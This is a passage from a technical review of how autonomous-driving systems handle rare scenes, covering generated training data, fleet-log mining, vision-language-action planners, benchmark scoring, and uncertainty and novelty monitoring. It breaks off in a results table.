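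### Generating new rare examples

A recording of a rare manoeuvre shows it only once, in one setting, so Park and colleagues use a diffusion model to create variations. The model learns to remove noise from examples. It then creates a new path by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step until a plausible path remains. Without guidance, it mostly produces common behaviour, because most of its training examples show common behaviour.

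Their method, GALTraj, steers it towards rare behaviour:

1. The researchers train a motion predictor in the usual way for two thirds of the planned training.
2. They flag every road user in the training data whose minADE exceeds a threshold, along with the scene.
3. For each flagged scene, the diffusion model generates new futures. For a flagged road user, it starts from the recorded path with a little noise added, a quarter of the way up the noise scale, so the new path stays close to the real one. For road users who interact strongly with the flagged one, it starts at 60% of the scale. For everybody else it starts from pure noise.
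4. At each step, a correction pushes the paths in the last group away from road edges and from other road users.
5. The researchers shift the time window, so that part of the generated future becomes history that the predictor receives as input.
6. They add the new scenes to the training data, train further and repeat the process. Older data gets a lower chance of selection, down to a fixed minimum.

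The threshold flagged less than 5% of the training data. Generating the scenes added less than 36% to the training time per pass and did not make the finished predictor slower.

Park and colleagues compared GALTraj with other training methods on two networks, QCNet and MTR. cRT first trains the whole network normally, then freezes the part that processes the scene and retrains only the part that outputs paths, using balanced data. "Unguided generation" uses the diffusion model without the steering. Each cell gives the minADE on the hardest 1% of cases, as ranked by an already trained predictor, followed by the minFDE over all cases, both in metres.

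| Training method | QCNet, Waymo | QCNet, *Argoverse 2* | MTR, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.81 / 0.654 | 4.47 / 0.545 | 7.71 / 0.806 |
| Resampling | 4.30 / 0.668 | 4.04 / 0.571 | 7.02 / 0.823 |
| cRT | 4.45 / 0.645 | 4.12 / 0.547 | 7.22 / 0.798 |
| Contrastive | 4.12 / 0.613 | 3.92 / 0.544 | 6.75 / 0.780 |
| Unguided generation | 4.56 / 0.612 | 4.40 / 0.530 | 7.70 / 0.794 |
| GALTraj | 3.43 / 0.558 | 3.76 / 0.524 | 5.87 / 0.773 |

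GALTraj reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 29%, 16% and 24% in three comparisons, and it also reduced the average error over all cases each time. These comparisons are better evidence than those for SAIL, because the network stays the same and every method trains on the same number of examples per pass.

GALTraj also improves prediction when each predictor is measured on its own worst errors. The error that QCNet exceeds in about one case in a thousand on Waymo fell from 8.42 to 6.05 metres, or 28%. The same measure fell by 22% on Argoverse 2 and by 25% for MTR. The choice of hard cases therefore did not exaggerate GALTraj's gain the way it may have exaggerated SAIL's.

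### Do generated examples add information?

A generated scene depends on the recordings used to train the generator, random noise, and the researchers' rules. Only the rules can add information about traffic that the recordings lack. If no recording shows a pickup being towed backwards, nothing in the training data would lead the generator to produce one.

Generated scenes can still help, because a predictor doesn't learn everything it could from a recording. A model trained repeatedly on one U-turn in the same traffic may treat a van parked on the corner as part of the pattern. Changing the other vehicles while keeping the U-turn gives the model a better chance of learning which details matter.

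The results fit this second explanation. On the hardest 1% of cases, generating new futures without guidance helped less than resampling real rare cases in all three columns, and it had almost no effect for MTR. Over all cases, unguided generation did better than resampling, which suggests that its variety prevented the overfitting that resampling causes.

Park and colleagues also removed parts of GALTraj one at a time. When the diffusion model no longer started from recorded paths, the one-in-a-thousand error rose from 6.05 to 7.56 metres, which erased nearly two thirds of the improvement over ordinary training. Most of the benefit for rare cases therefore depended on keeping the generated behaviour close to something a real driver had done. Without the rules about road edges and collisions, the error was 6.52 metres and the overall minFDE rose from 0.558 to 0.601, so the rules added something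 the generator had not learned from its data.

However, every variant in that experiment used the diffusion model, so the results do not show whether an alteration that needs less compute, such as moving the surrounding cars at random and shifting the time window, would work as well.

On the scenes used to train GALTraj, the error on the hardest 1% fell by 69%, from 7.38 to 2.29 metres, compared with 29% on new scenes. The researchers conclude that existing networks have enough capacity to represent rare cases. The result does show that, but a network can also reach a low error on its training scenes by memorising them, and most of the gain did not carry over to new scenes. The starting model was probably an earlier version of the fully trained one, because it did worse on its own training data than the fully trained one did on new data. Some of the 69% reduction may therefore come from ordinary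 further training.

The method limits what a predictor can learn in two ways. The rule that keeps vehicles apart makes crashes unlikely in the generated scenes, although crashes are among the events with the least data. The method can also separate an action from its cause. If a driver braked for a car that pulled out, and the generator sends that car elsewhere, the predictor is trained on a driver who brakes for no apparent reason. Giving less freedom to road users who interact with the flagged one reduces this risk, but only if the diffusion model correctly identifies them.

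### Mining fleet logs for failures

Developers with large fleets can also search their recordings for more real examples of the cases the model gets wrong. Unlike generating examples, this can add evidence that the training data lacked.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, describe a system called Meteor that automates the search at Mobileye. They present it as a modern form of boosting, an older technique that trains repeatedly on the examples a model gets wrong. Ordinary boosting works badly on driving data because some of the worst "failures" are wrong labels or freak images, and extra training on those makes the model worse. Meteor therefore looks for kinds of scenario in which the model fails repeatedly. In symbols, the aim is to minimise

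max over s of E[loss on G(s)],

where s is a scenario that a person could describe in words and G(s) is a collection of its variations. Averaging over the variations makes a single bad label matter less.

An AI agent built on a vision-language model writes a possible explanation for a single failure, for example that the model being tested under-rates pedestrians whose legs or head are out of sight. The agent then writes search queries, such as "Feet hidden by car hood", and retrieves matching clips from an index of millions of hours of driving. If the tested model does significantly worse on those clips than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the clips on for training. When the index holds too few examples, a second tool, Genario, generates artificial ones. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Genario can vary the weather, lighting, road layout and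 position of obstacles.

Neither post reports how much Meteor improves accuracy on rare or ordinary scenarios. The case for Meteor rests on its logic and a few illustrations, and both posts promote Mobileye's own tools.

The logic is sensible, but the acceptance test is weak. Half-hidden pedestrians are harder for any model to detect than fully visible ones, so an above-average loss does not show a fault that training can fix. A stronger test would retrain the model on some of the clips and check whether it improved on the others. The illustrations also mostly concern perception, such as detecting hidden pedestrians and debris on the road, where a model can learn from more examples what an object looks like. It is less clear that more examples would help a model infer what a driver intends when the driver's earlier movement gives no clue.

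Mobileye says that Meteor does not target "black swans", combinations of circumstances so unusual that they will almost never recur. This is a reasonable use of limited effort, but how much of the danger comes from such events is still unknown. Meteor can also find only the kinds of failure that a vision-language model can describe. For example, a predictor that slightly misjudges how fast cyclists slow down on wet hills might fail often without any single clip looking unusual.

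The formula also does not include how often each scenario occurs. Taken literally, it would put the scenario with the highest loss first in training, so an aeroplane on the road could come before the double-parked cars that a vehicle passes every day. Both examples appear in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's gallery of long-tail scenarios. To reduce harm, a developer would have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs and how severe the outcome could be.

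## Do driving models that reason in language handle rare scenes better?

Training a model to handle rare scenes requires examples of them, and for some scenes there are almost none. A model pretrained on text and images from the internet may already have learned what a flooded road is, or that a scooter can fall off a truck, without training on driving recordings of either. If it can use this knowledge on the road, its advantage over other models should be largest in rare scenes.

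Researchers test this idea with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a path for the vehicle. Training such a model on explanations of driving decisions improves its paths. There is much less evidence that having the model write an explanation while driving also helps, and a wrong explanation can lead the model to choose a worse path.

### From camera images to a path

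NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder converts each camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, receives these tokens and the vehicle's recent motion. It writes a short rationale, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.
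3. A second network, the action expert, takes the vision-language model's internal record of the images and the rationale. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them over five or ten steps until they form a plan of acceleration and curvature for about six seconds.
4. Equations of vehicle motion turn that plan into a path.

The rationale is an input to the action expert, so a change in the text can change the path.

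NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving and attached rationales to 700,000 video segments. Rationales in older datasets were often vague ("be cautious"), cited irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, or mentioned events that had not happened yet. For NVIDIA's dataset, human annotators and an automatic labelling system had to pick the driving decision from a fixed list and cite only causes that were visible beforehand.

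### Waymo's benchmark of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo benchmark of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras. Waymo withholds the answers for 1,505 of them for testing. The segments cover 11 types of scenario: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, cut-ins, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, debris and animals, special vehicles such as ambulances, a hand-picked "Spotlight" group, and others.

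The researchers found these segments by combining a multimodal language model with rules that use Waymo's automatic labels. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving logs, this search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.11%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the original total.

That figure is a share of miles, not the probability that such a scene occurs in a given mile or encounter. If a typical segment covers 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, 2,070 miles would contain about 15,000 segments, or one for every 430 miles driven. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would then meet such a scene about every 12 days. Many of the scenes are uncommon rather than extraordinary. For example, one selection criterion is a lane merge on a freeway.

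The estimated share of driving that meets the criteria is probably too low, because reviewers could reject scenes the search had wrongly selected but could not add scenes it had missed.

### Scoring a path when several would do

Suppose a scooter falls from a truck and lands 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 metres per second. In the recording, the driver brakes hard and stops after 12 metres. Changing into an empty lane would also have been safe, but after five seconds the car would be 43 metres from its recorded position. If the car braked too gently and stopped after 18 metres, it would hit the scooter but end only 6 metres from its recorded position. Scoring paths by their distance from the recorded path would therefore rank the collision above the lane change.

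Waymo's Rater Feedback Score replaces the single recorded path with three that human raters have marked from 0 to 10. An existing motion model proposes up to 64 paths for the critical moment, software narrows them down to a dozen or fewer, and the raters choose three, including at least one good one. A model's path earns the full mark of a rated path if it stays close enough. Otherwise it earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0),

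where s is the rated path's mark and m is the model's distance from that path divided by the permitted distance, sideways or lengthways, whichever ratio is larger. At 11 metres per second or more, the permitted distances are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. They shrink to half of that for a car that starts at walking pace. The score takes the best result among the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages the two, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

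If the raters gave braking a 10 and the lane change an 8, a model that changes lanes now gets 8. With steady braking, the path that hits the scooter gets 3.4 for its position after three seconds and 10 for its position after five, or 6.7 on average. The two paths are ranked correctly, but 6.7 is too high for a collision. The lengthways tolerance is too wide to separate a stop just before an obstacle from a stop just after it.

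The scoring also penalizes collisions lightly. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, although they may deduct more when several faults coincide. The minimum score of 4 is similarly lenient, since a car that turns right where every rated path turns left still gets 4. The score is still better than distance alone. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 systems submitted to Waymo.

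### Do models that use language score higher?

The table gives scores on Waymo's secret test, as reported by Xu and colleagues, *NoRD* (2026), *DriveMA* (2026), and Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The overall score is the average of the scores for the 11 scenario types.

| System | What it writes before the path | Overall | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Nothing | 7.54 | 6.67 |
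| AutoVLA | Rationale | 7.56 | not given |
| NoRD | Nothing, but built as a vision-language-action model | 7.71 | 6.53 |
| DiffusionLTF | Nothing | 7.72 | 6.41 |
| HMVLM | Rationale | 7.74 | not given |
| UniPlan | Nothing | 7.78 | 6.65 |
| FROST-Drive | Nothing | 7.86 | 7.09 |
| Poutine | Rationale | 7.99 | not given |
| RAP | Nothing | 8.04 | not given |
| DriveMA-2B | Name of a manoeuvre | 8.06 | 7.25 |
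| Alpamayo 1.5, as adapted by Seo and Joa | Rationale | 8.14 | not given |

The two best systems in the table use language, but RAP, which generates no text, scores within 0.1 of the top. Seo and Joa's system leads the next best, a larger version of DriveMA that scored 8.08, by only 0.06. Differences this small are weak evidence that one system is better than another. If scores for single segments had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 1,505 segments would have a standard error of about 0.05.

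Some of the variation comes from differences in training. Poutine and AutoVLA both write rationales and use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. Poutine's training judged outputs by the Rater Feedback Score, and AutoVLA's by distance to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues think this is the main reason Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning. *DriveMA* also trained directly on the score, using 479 rated examples. Any system trained on the score may learn to satisfy the raters' tolerances without its safety improving as much.

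Broad knowledge alone did not produce a good result. Waymo's baseline, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini Flash fine-tuned on the benchmark's training segments, scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network without language. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Gemini, because the baseline shrinks all eight camera views into one image of 768 by 768 pixels and writes no rationale.

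The Spotlight group is the most relevant to the hypothesis, because Waymo chose its scenes by using Gemini to search driving logs for unusual objects. DriveMA-2B leads FROST-Drive by 0.16 on Spotlight and by 0.20 overall, so its advantage is no larger in the scenes where general knowledge should matter most. *NoRD* reports scores for every scene type. Its model did best on single-lane manoeuvres (8.31) and construction (8.07), worse on debris and animals (7.70), and much worse on Spotlight (6.53). So a model built on language pretraining still has the most trouble with the strangest scenes, at least when it does not write out its reasoning.

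### Training on explanations

The systems on Waymo's leaderboard differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) reports a more controlled test on a new dataset of 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from the self-driving company Motional.

The candidates were more than 100,000 clips from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 based on the front camera's footage. Human experts checked every clip rated 5 or higher and accepted 82% of them. An unusual object could earn a clip a high rating only if it changed what the recorded vehicle did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule removes irrelevant oddities, but it may also remove hazards that the vehicle should have reacted to and didn't.

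Most of the selected clips are only moderately difficult. About 81% are rated 5 or 6, and 0.4%, or about 80 clips, are rated 9 or 10. Work zones make up 43% of the training clips.

AI models drafted three kinds of annotation for each clip, and software checks or human experts verified them. Spatial annotations describe where objects are and how they move. Decision annotations explain what the vehicle did and why. Counterfactual annotations cover the consequences of alternative actions, such as the risk of changing lanes into a stationary truck.

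The researchers trained several versions of their own model, nuVLA, with the same design and clips, changing only the annotations. A path that leaves the road or causes a collision with another road user scores 0. Other paths can score up to 100, weighted 50% for closeness to the recorded end point, 30% for progress and 20% for comfort.

| System | Annotations used in training | Planning score | Average path error |
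|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no language | None of the three | 55.7 | 2.05 m |
| DiffusionDrive, no language | None of the three | 57.9 | 1.93 m |
| nuVLA | None of the three | 65.0 | 1.94 m |
| nuVLA | Spatial | 70.6 | 1.60 m |
| nuVLA | Decision | 70.9 | 1.68 m |
| nuVLA | All three | 73.1 | 1.56 m |

Using all three kinds of annotation raised the score by about 8 points, and the gain was similar when the researchers repeated the training with three random starting points. The share of paths that left the road fell from 7.9% to 3.8%. These results are the best evidence that learning from explanations helps a model drive in unusual scenes. But the dataset contains no ordinary driving, so the test cannot show whether explanations help more in rare scenes than in ordinary ones.

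It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning. Spatial annotations, which are mostly positions, distances and speeds, helped almost as much as decision annotations, and a network without language could learn from them too. Even without the annotations, nuVLA scored 7 points more than DiffusionDrive, although their path errors were nearly equal. Huang and colleagues did not match the two designs' inputs or training budgets, so language pretraining is only one possible cause of the difference.

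In all of these tests, nuVLA wrote no explanation before planning. Another version, trained with decision annotations to write one first, scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for the version that planned directly. The benefit came from training on the explanations, and writing one while driving added nothing.

*Alpamayo-R1* offers more support for the idea that reasoning in language helps in rare scenes. NVIDIA compared three small versions of its model. Each version predicted six paths, and the best one was scored by its average error over six seconds. In ordinary scenes, the error was 0.834 metres for a version trained on paths alone and 0.794 metres for one that also wrote rationales, a reduction of 5%. In hard scenes, writing rationales reduced the error by about 13%, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. The third version, which only named its manoeuvre, had an error of 0.928 metres in hard scenes,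 so it achieved about half of that reduction.

The hypothesis predicts a larger gain in hard scenes, but NVIDIA describes these scenes as ones that intuitively call for complex reasoning. A test set chosen on that basis may favour the model that reasons. The comparison also changes both the training and the writing, so it cannot separate their effects as the nuVLA experiment does.

### Knowing what an object is and where it will go

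Huang and colleagues also asked several vision-language models more than 16,000 questions about driving scenes. Without special training, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer to 69% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene. When it had to give coordinates for an object, it was close enough only 2.4% of the time. It chose the right answer to only 38% of the questions about the risks of alternative actions.

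Fine-tuning on the dataset raised the best model's accuracy on the coordinate questions to around 50%, but its forecasts remained poor. When it predicted another road user's path over five seconds, its average error was 16 metres, and only 0.2% of its predictions were within 1 metre of the actual path on average. Motion predictors that work from tracked positions are usually off by a few metres over similar periods. A language model may therefore recognise that a cyclist is losing control but fail to predict where the cyclist will be in three seconds, and planning requires both.

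### When the car's actions change the scene

All the results so far come from open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a recording without carrying it out. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its plan and must respond to what happens next. NVIDIA's simulator, AlpaSim, rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions, so the camera images change when the car leaves the recorded path.

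NVIDIA tested its model on 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The model went off the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for a version without rationales. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction. That is a difference of about one scene, and the paper gives margins of 2 to 3 percentage points for both rates. The average distance between failures rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA left out encounters that were not the car's fault, the distance was nearly the same for both versions, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

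Seo and Joa tested a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, in 300 AlpaSim scenes. With its rationale, the model completed 252 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, and it caused 13 collisions. When they hid the rationale from the action expert, the model completed 243 scenes and caused 21 collisions. Each scene ran only once per setting, and differences of this size could be due to chance. The model had also learned to plan with a rationale, so hiding it may hurt performance more than training without one would.

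In Seo and Joa's open-loop test, hiding the rationale had the opposite effect, reducing the path error by 3.3%. Results from recordings are therefore weak evidence of how a rationale affects a car whose decisions change the situations it faces next.

These simulations are only partly interactive. In NVIDIA's test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake or make room for the car. NVIDIA also excluded failures more than 4 metres from the recorded path because the images become unreliable there. This leaves out some of the larger evasive manoeuvres. In Seo and Joa's test, the car made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds.

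### Does the rationale match the path?

A model's stated reasoning can sound right even when the car does something else. NVIDIA checked for this by translating each planned path into simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and comparing them with the actions named in the text. After ordinary training on recorded examples, the actions matched in 62% of cases. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, adding rewards one at a time.

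| Training | Grade of rationale (0 to 5) | Text and path agree | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good rationales | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the rationales made them read better but match the path less often. Adding a reward for agreement between rationale and path fixed most of this problem, but about one in six rationales still did not match. The reward for safe paths, which does not involve language, reduced close encounters the most.

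Agreement between a model's rationale and its planned path is also a limited test, because both can be wrong. If the rationale is that the car is slowing for a pedestrian, it agrees with a path that slows down, even if there is no pedestrian. Seo and Joa cite a 2026 workshop study by Mayumu and colleagues in which fewer than half of a driving model's rationales matched the scene. They also show a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's rationale was to change lanes where no lane change was possible, and the planned path followed the rationale.

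Seo and Joa's remedy is to control how strongly the rationale affects the path. At each step of planning, the action expert computes one adjustment with the rationale, v₁, and one without it, v₀. The model then uses

v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀).

Setting the rationale's weight w to 1 gives the original model, 0 removes the rationale's influence, and 2 doubles it. The original model scored 8.24 on 358 rated Waymo frames. Cutting the weight to 0.25 lowered the score by only 0.09, while doubling it lowered the score by 0.26. A small network that chose the weight at every step scored 8.30, and in AlpaSim it completed 262 of the 300 scenes with 7 collisions. The improvement on Waymo is slight, and Seo and Joa used those same frames to pick the best of four training stages. Still, the result suggests that the rationale influences the original model too much in some scenes.

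### The cost of delay and invented hazards

Generating a written explanation delays the driving plan. NVIDIA's model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, including 70 to generate a 40-token rationale. At 40 miles per hour, the car travels about 1.3 metres in those 70 milliseconds, which is tolerable. The version of nuVLA that writes explanations takes 1.7 seconds on similar hardware, compared with 0.2 seconds without them. At the same speed, the car covers 31 metres before the plan is ready instead of 4, and a hazard that needs such a long explanation may be over by then.

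The harm from invented hazards is harder to estimate, because neither NVIDIA nor Seo and Joa count how often an invented object makes the car brake or swerve. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only on recorded examples can cite causes that are not in the scene, and NVIDIA rewards good rationales during training partly to prevent this.

A benchmark made up of rare scenes doesn't measure how often a model invents hazards in ordinary scenes, which make up nearly all driving. Suppose 0.03% of scenes contain a real unusual hazard and the model reacts to every one. If it also invents a hazard in 1% of ordinary scenes, it will react to about 33 invented hazards for each real one.

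## Can a vehicle tell that it is in a situation it predicts badly?

A vehicle can tell only to a limited degree when its predictions are unreliable. Current methods identify unfamiliar scenes and likely failures better than chance, but dangerous moments are so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. The ability would still be valuable, because a vehicle that could recognise an unreliable forecast could slow down or call for help even if its training had not included the scenario. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that autonomous vehicles will need to detect surprises, because finding and fixing hazards one at a time may never make them safe enough.

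### How a predictor learns its probabilities

The simplest warning sign would be the predictor's own probabilities. If they were calibrated in rare scenes, the planner could use them directly, without a separate alarm.

Many predictors describe the future as a mixture of bell curves. In the version used by De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, each mode k has a predicted path μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a probability πₖ. Training minimizes

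L = −ln Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

where x is the path the road user actually took and N is the height of the bell curve at that path. Let rₖ be the share of the sum that comes from mode k. If the network computes its probabilities in the usual way, with a softmax function, each training step moves the score behind πₖ in proportion to rₖ − πₖ.

Suppose a predictor has a mode in which the pedestrian at the gap crosses. When a pedestrian in the training data crosses, that mode's share is close to 1 and its probability rises. When a pedestrian walks on, the share is close to 0 and the probability falls slightly. Over many similar encounters, these increases and decreases balance when the probability equals the frequency of crossing, so training moves the probabilities toward calibration.

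A model can learn the probability of a rare outcome only where its training data contains enough similar encounters. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred steps out, but the data contains just 50 comparable encounters. There is a 60% chance that none of them shows a crossing, in which case all 50 push the predicted probability of crossing towards zero. If a crossing does appear, its share of the data is at least 2%, twice the true rate, so the model may instead overestimate the probability. But the outcomes it underestimates include all those missing from the data, where a warning matters most. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, likewise note that a model's probabilities can be wrong where data is sparse, because they too are learned from long-tailed data.

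The small number of modes adds to the problem. With six modes, training may lower the loss more by splitting a common outcome into a fast and a slow version than by reserving a mode for an outcome that occurs once in a hundred encounters. The rare outcome then lies far from the centre of every bell curve. A curve with a spread of 1 metre is only about 1% as high 3 metres from its centre as it is at the centre.

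Networks can also become overconfident. Once a network has partly memorised its training scenes, it can reduce the loss further by pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1. It will then give equally extreme probabilities in new scenes, where it is wrong more often. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, warn that networks may give false results with high confidence even in environments they were not trained on.

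### Tests of calibration

According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), most researchers working on motion prediction produce several possible paths with probabilities but rarely test whether those probabilities match what happens. Testing them for rare outcomes also takes a lot of data. Checking a predicted probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 comparable encounters.

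Some papers use a substitute for a direct measure of calibration. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) relies mainly on mean average precision, the ranking score of the Waymo challenge, to judge the quality of the predicted distribution and the calibration of its confidences. That score depends on the order of the confidences, not their values, so a predictor could report 0.9 and 0.8 when the true frequencies were 0.6 and 0.5 without lowering its score.

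Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on unfamiliar data in *ControlledShifts*. They withheld the 15% of about 45,000 Waymo scenes that had the most background agents, meaning road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the vehicle's behaviour. They then removed those agents from the withheld scenes and tested four predictors on the edited scenes. Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE gives the average penalty for assigning a low probability to the predicted path that ended closest to the true endpoint.

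| Predictor | minFDE, familiar scenes | minFDE, withheld scenes | Penalty, familiar scenes | Penalty, withheld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.63 m | 3.34 m | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 m | 5.45 m | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Wayformer | 2.43 m | 2.94 m | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.93 m | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The penalty rose for three of the four models. MTR's rose by about as much as it would if the probability of the nearest mode fell from 0.28 to 0.21. AutoBot's stayed at 0.694, or (5/6)², which is the penalty for giving each of six modes a probability of one sixth. Its probabilities therefore seem to have carried no information, even in familiar scenes.

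These figures show that the predictors became worse at identifying their best mode, but not that they became overconfident. Lower probabilities would be correct if the withheld scenes were more ambiguous. A calibration test would group forecasts by their predicted probability and count how often the forecasts in each group came true.

Evidence from perception suggests that calibration gets worse when the data changes. After training, developers often adjust a network's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the network's scores by a constant T. With T = 2, odds of 99 to 1 against an event become √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1, so its probability rises from 1% to about 9%. Developers choose T using ordinary data, and one constant cannot correct overconfidence that occurs only in rare scenes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested post-training adjustments on 3D object detectors. When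 the researchers corrupted the sensor data, the adjusted probabilities were hardly better calibrated than the unadjusted ones. Methods that also accounted for how densely the training data covered similar inputs did consistently better, but they depend on recognising that an input is unfamiliar.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's probabilities with a safety margin based on its past errors. It works like this for the end point of a path:

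1. Take n recorded scenes that the predictor did not see in training. In each, measure the distance from the true end point to the nearest mode.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the distances from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scenes and α = 0.1, this is the 900th.
3. On the road, draw a circle with that radius around the end point of every mode.

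If the new scene comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls within the circles is at least 90%. This holds however good or bad the predictor is, because a poor one gets larger circles.

But the 90% is an average over all scenes. If 1% of scenes are abnormal, the circles could contain the true end point in 90.7% of ordinary scenes but only 20% of abnormal ones, and still average 90%. The guarantee also fails if the traffic changes after the developer collects the recordings.

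Raising the target to 99% would cover more abnormal scenes, but the circles would be so large that a car that kept out of all of them could hardly drive in a city. The results for Q-EANet on nuScenes imply that the cases in its worst 5% but outside its worst 1% had an average error of 9.7 metres after six seconds. A 99% circle would need at least that radius, so it would be more than five lanes wide.

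A developer could instead compute a separate radius for each kind of scene. Each kind needs at least 19 recorded examples to get a finite radius at a 95% target, and 999 at a 99.9% target. Those numbers are hard to reach for events that are missing from most datasets. The vehicle also has to recognise which kind of scene it is in before it can use the right radius, so a vehicle that uses conformal prediction still has to be able to detect abnormal scenes.

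### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models with the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. The models should make similar forecasts in situations where training data is plentiful. When data is sparse, the random start has more influence and the forecasts differ more, so disagreement between the models can serve as a warning.

Zhou and colleagues built a planner that uses this spread without ever raising an alarm. It generates candidate paths for the car and calculates the cost of each under every model's forecast, with an infinite cost for a collision. It then picks the path whose worst cost is lowest:

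best path = arg min over paths of (max over models of cost).

Suppose a car's planner assigns a penalty of 1 to keeping speed, 3 to slowing down and infinity to a collision, then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case penalty. If nine models predict that a pedestrian will walk on and one predicts that she will cross, the car slows down, because keeping speed would cause a collision if the one model is right.

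They tested the planner on an unprotected left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the other cars ignored the traffic lights.

| Number of models | Plans without a collision | Average planned speed | Average planned speed, commonest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 99.23% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
| 5 | 99.61% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 99.65% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

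Using ten models cut the share of plans that led to a collision from 1.91% to 0.35%. The average planned speed fell by 18%, but by less than 2% in the most common cases, so the extra caution was mostly in less common cases, as it should be. Using two models gave almost three quarters of the safety gain and reduced speed by 3%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on rebuilt versions of the driving cases used to train them, which weakens the test because even the rarest cases were not new. Slowing down may also make a plan safer whatever the reason for it, and the test did not include a single-model planner that simply drove more cautiously. The method also judges each path by its worst forecast, however unlikely. Adding models can make that forecast worse but never better, so a large enough ensemble might brake for almost anything.

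In a test on real recordings, an ensemble was barely better than guessing at telling unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. De Vita and colleagues use the Shifts dataset, whose test recordings include cities and kinds of weather absent from training. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. An older uncertainty method had an AUROC of 52.8% with one model and 52.1% with five. This suggests that disagreement within an ensemble is a weak sign of unfamiliar surroundings. It does not prove that ensembles miss bad forecasts, because a predictor may still do well in a new city.

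The models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. For example, ten models might all have made the same wrong prediction about the pickup that was towed backwards in Phoenix.

### Reconstruction error and novelty scores

A separate monitor can look for unfamiliar inputs without using the predictor's forecasts. One common type is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. After training on ordinary driving, it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly.

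*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes a monitor of this kind called SelfOracle. Stocco and Calzana fitted a statistical distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving and set a threshold that only a chosen share of normal images should exceed. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. They tested it in 72 simulations with three driving networks at up to 30 miles per hour, and added darkness, rain, snow and fog to most of the simulations. The monitor had to raise an alarm during a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

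| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms, familiar conditions | False alarms, added weather or darkness | Share of alarms that were real, added weather or darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
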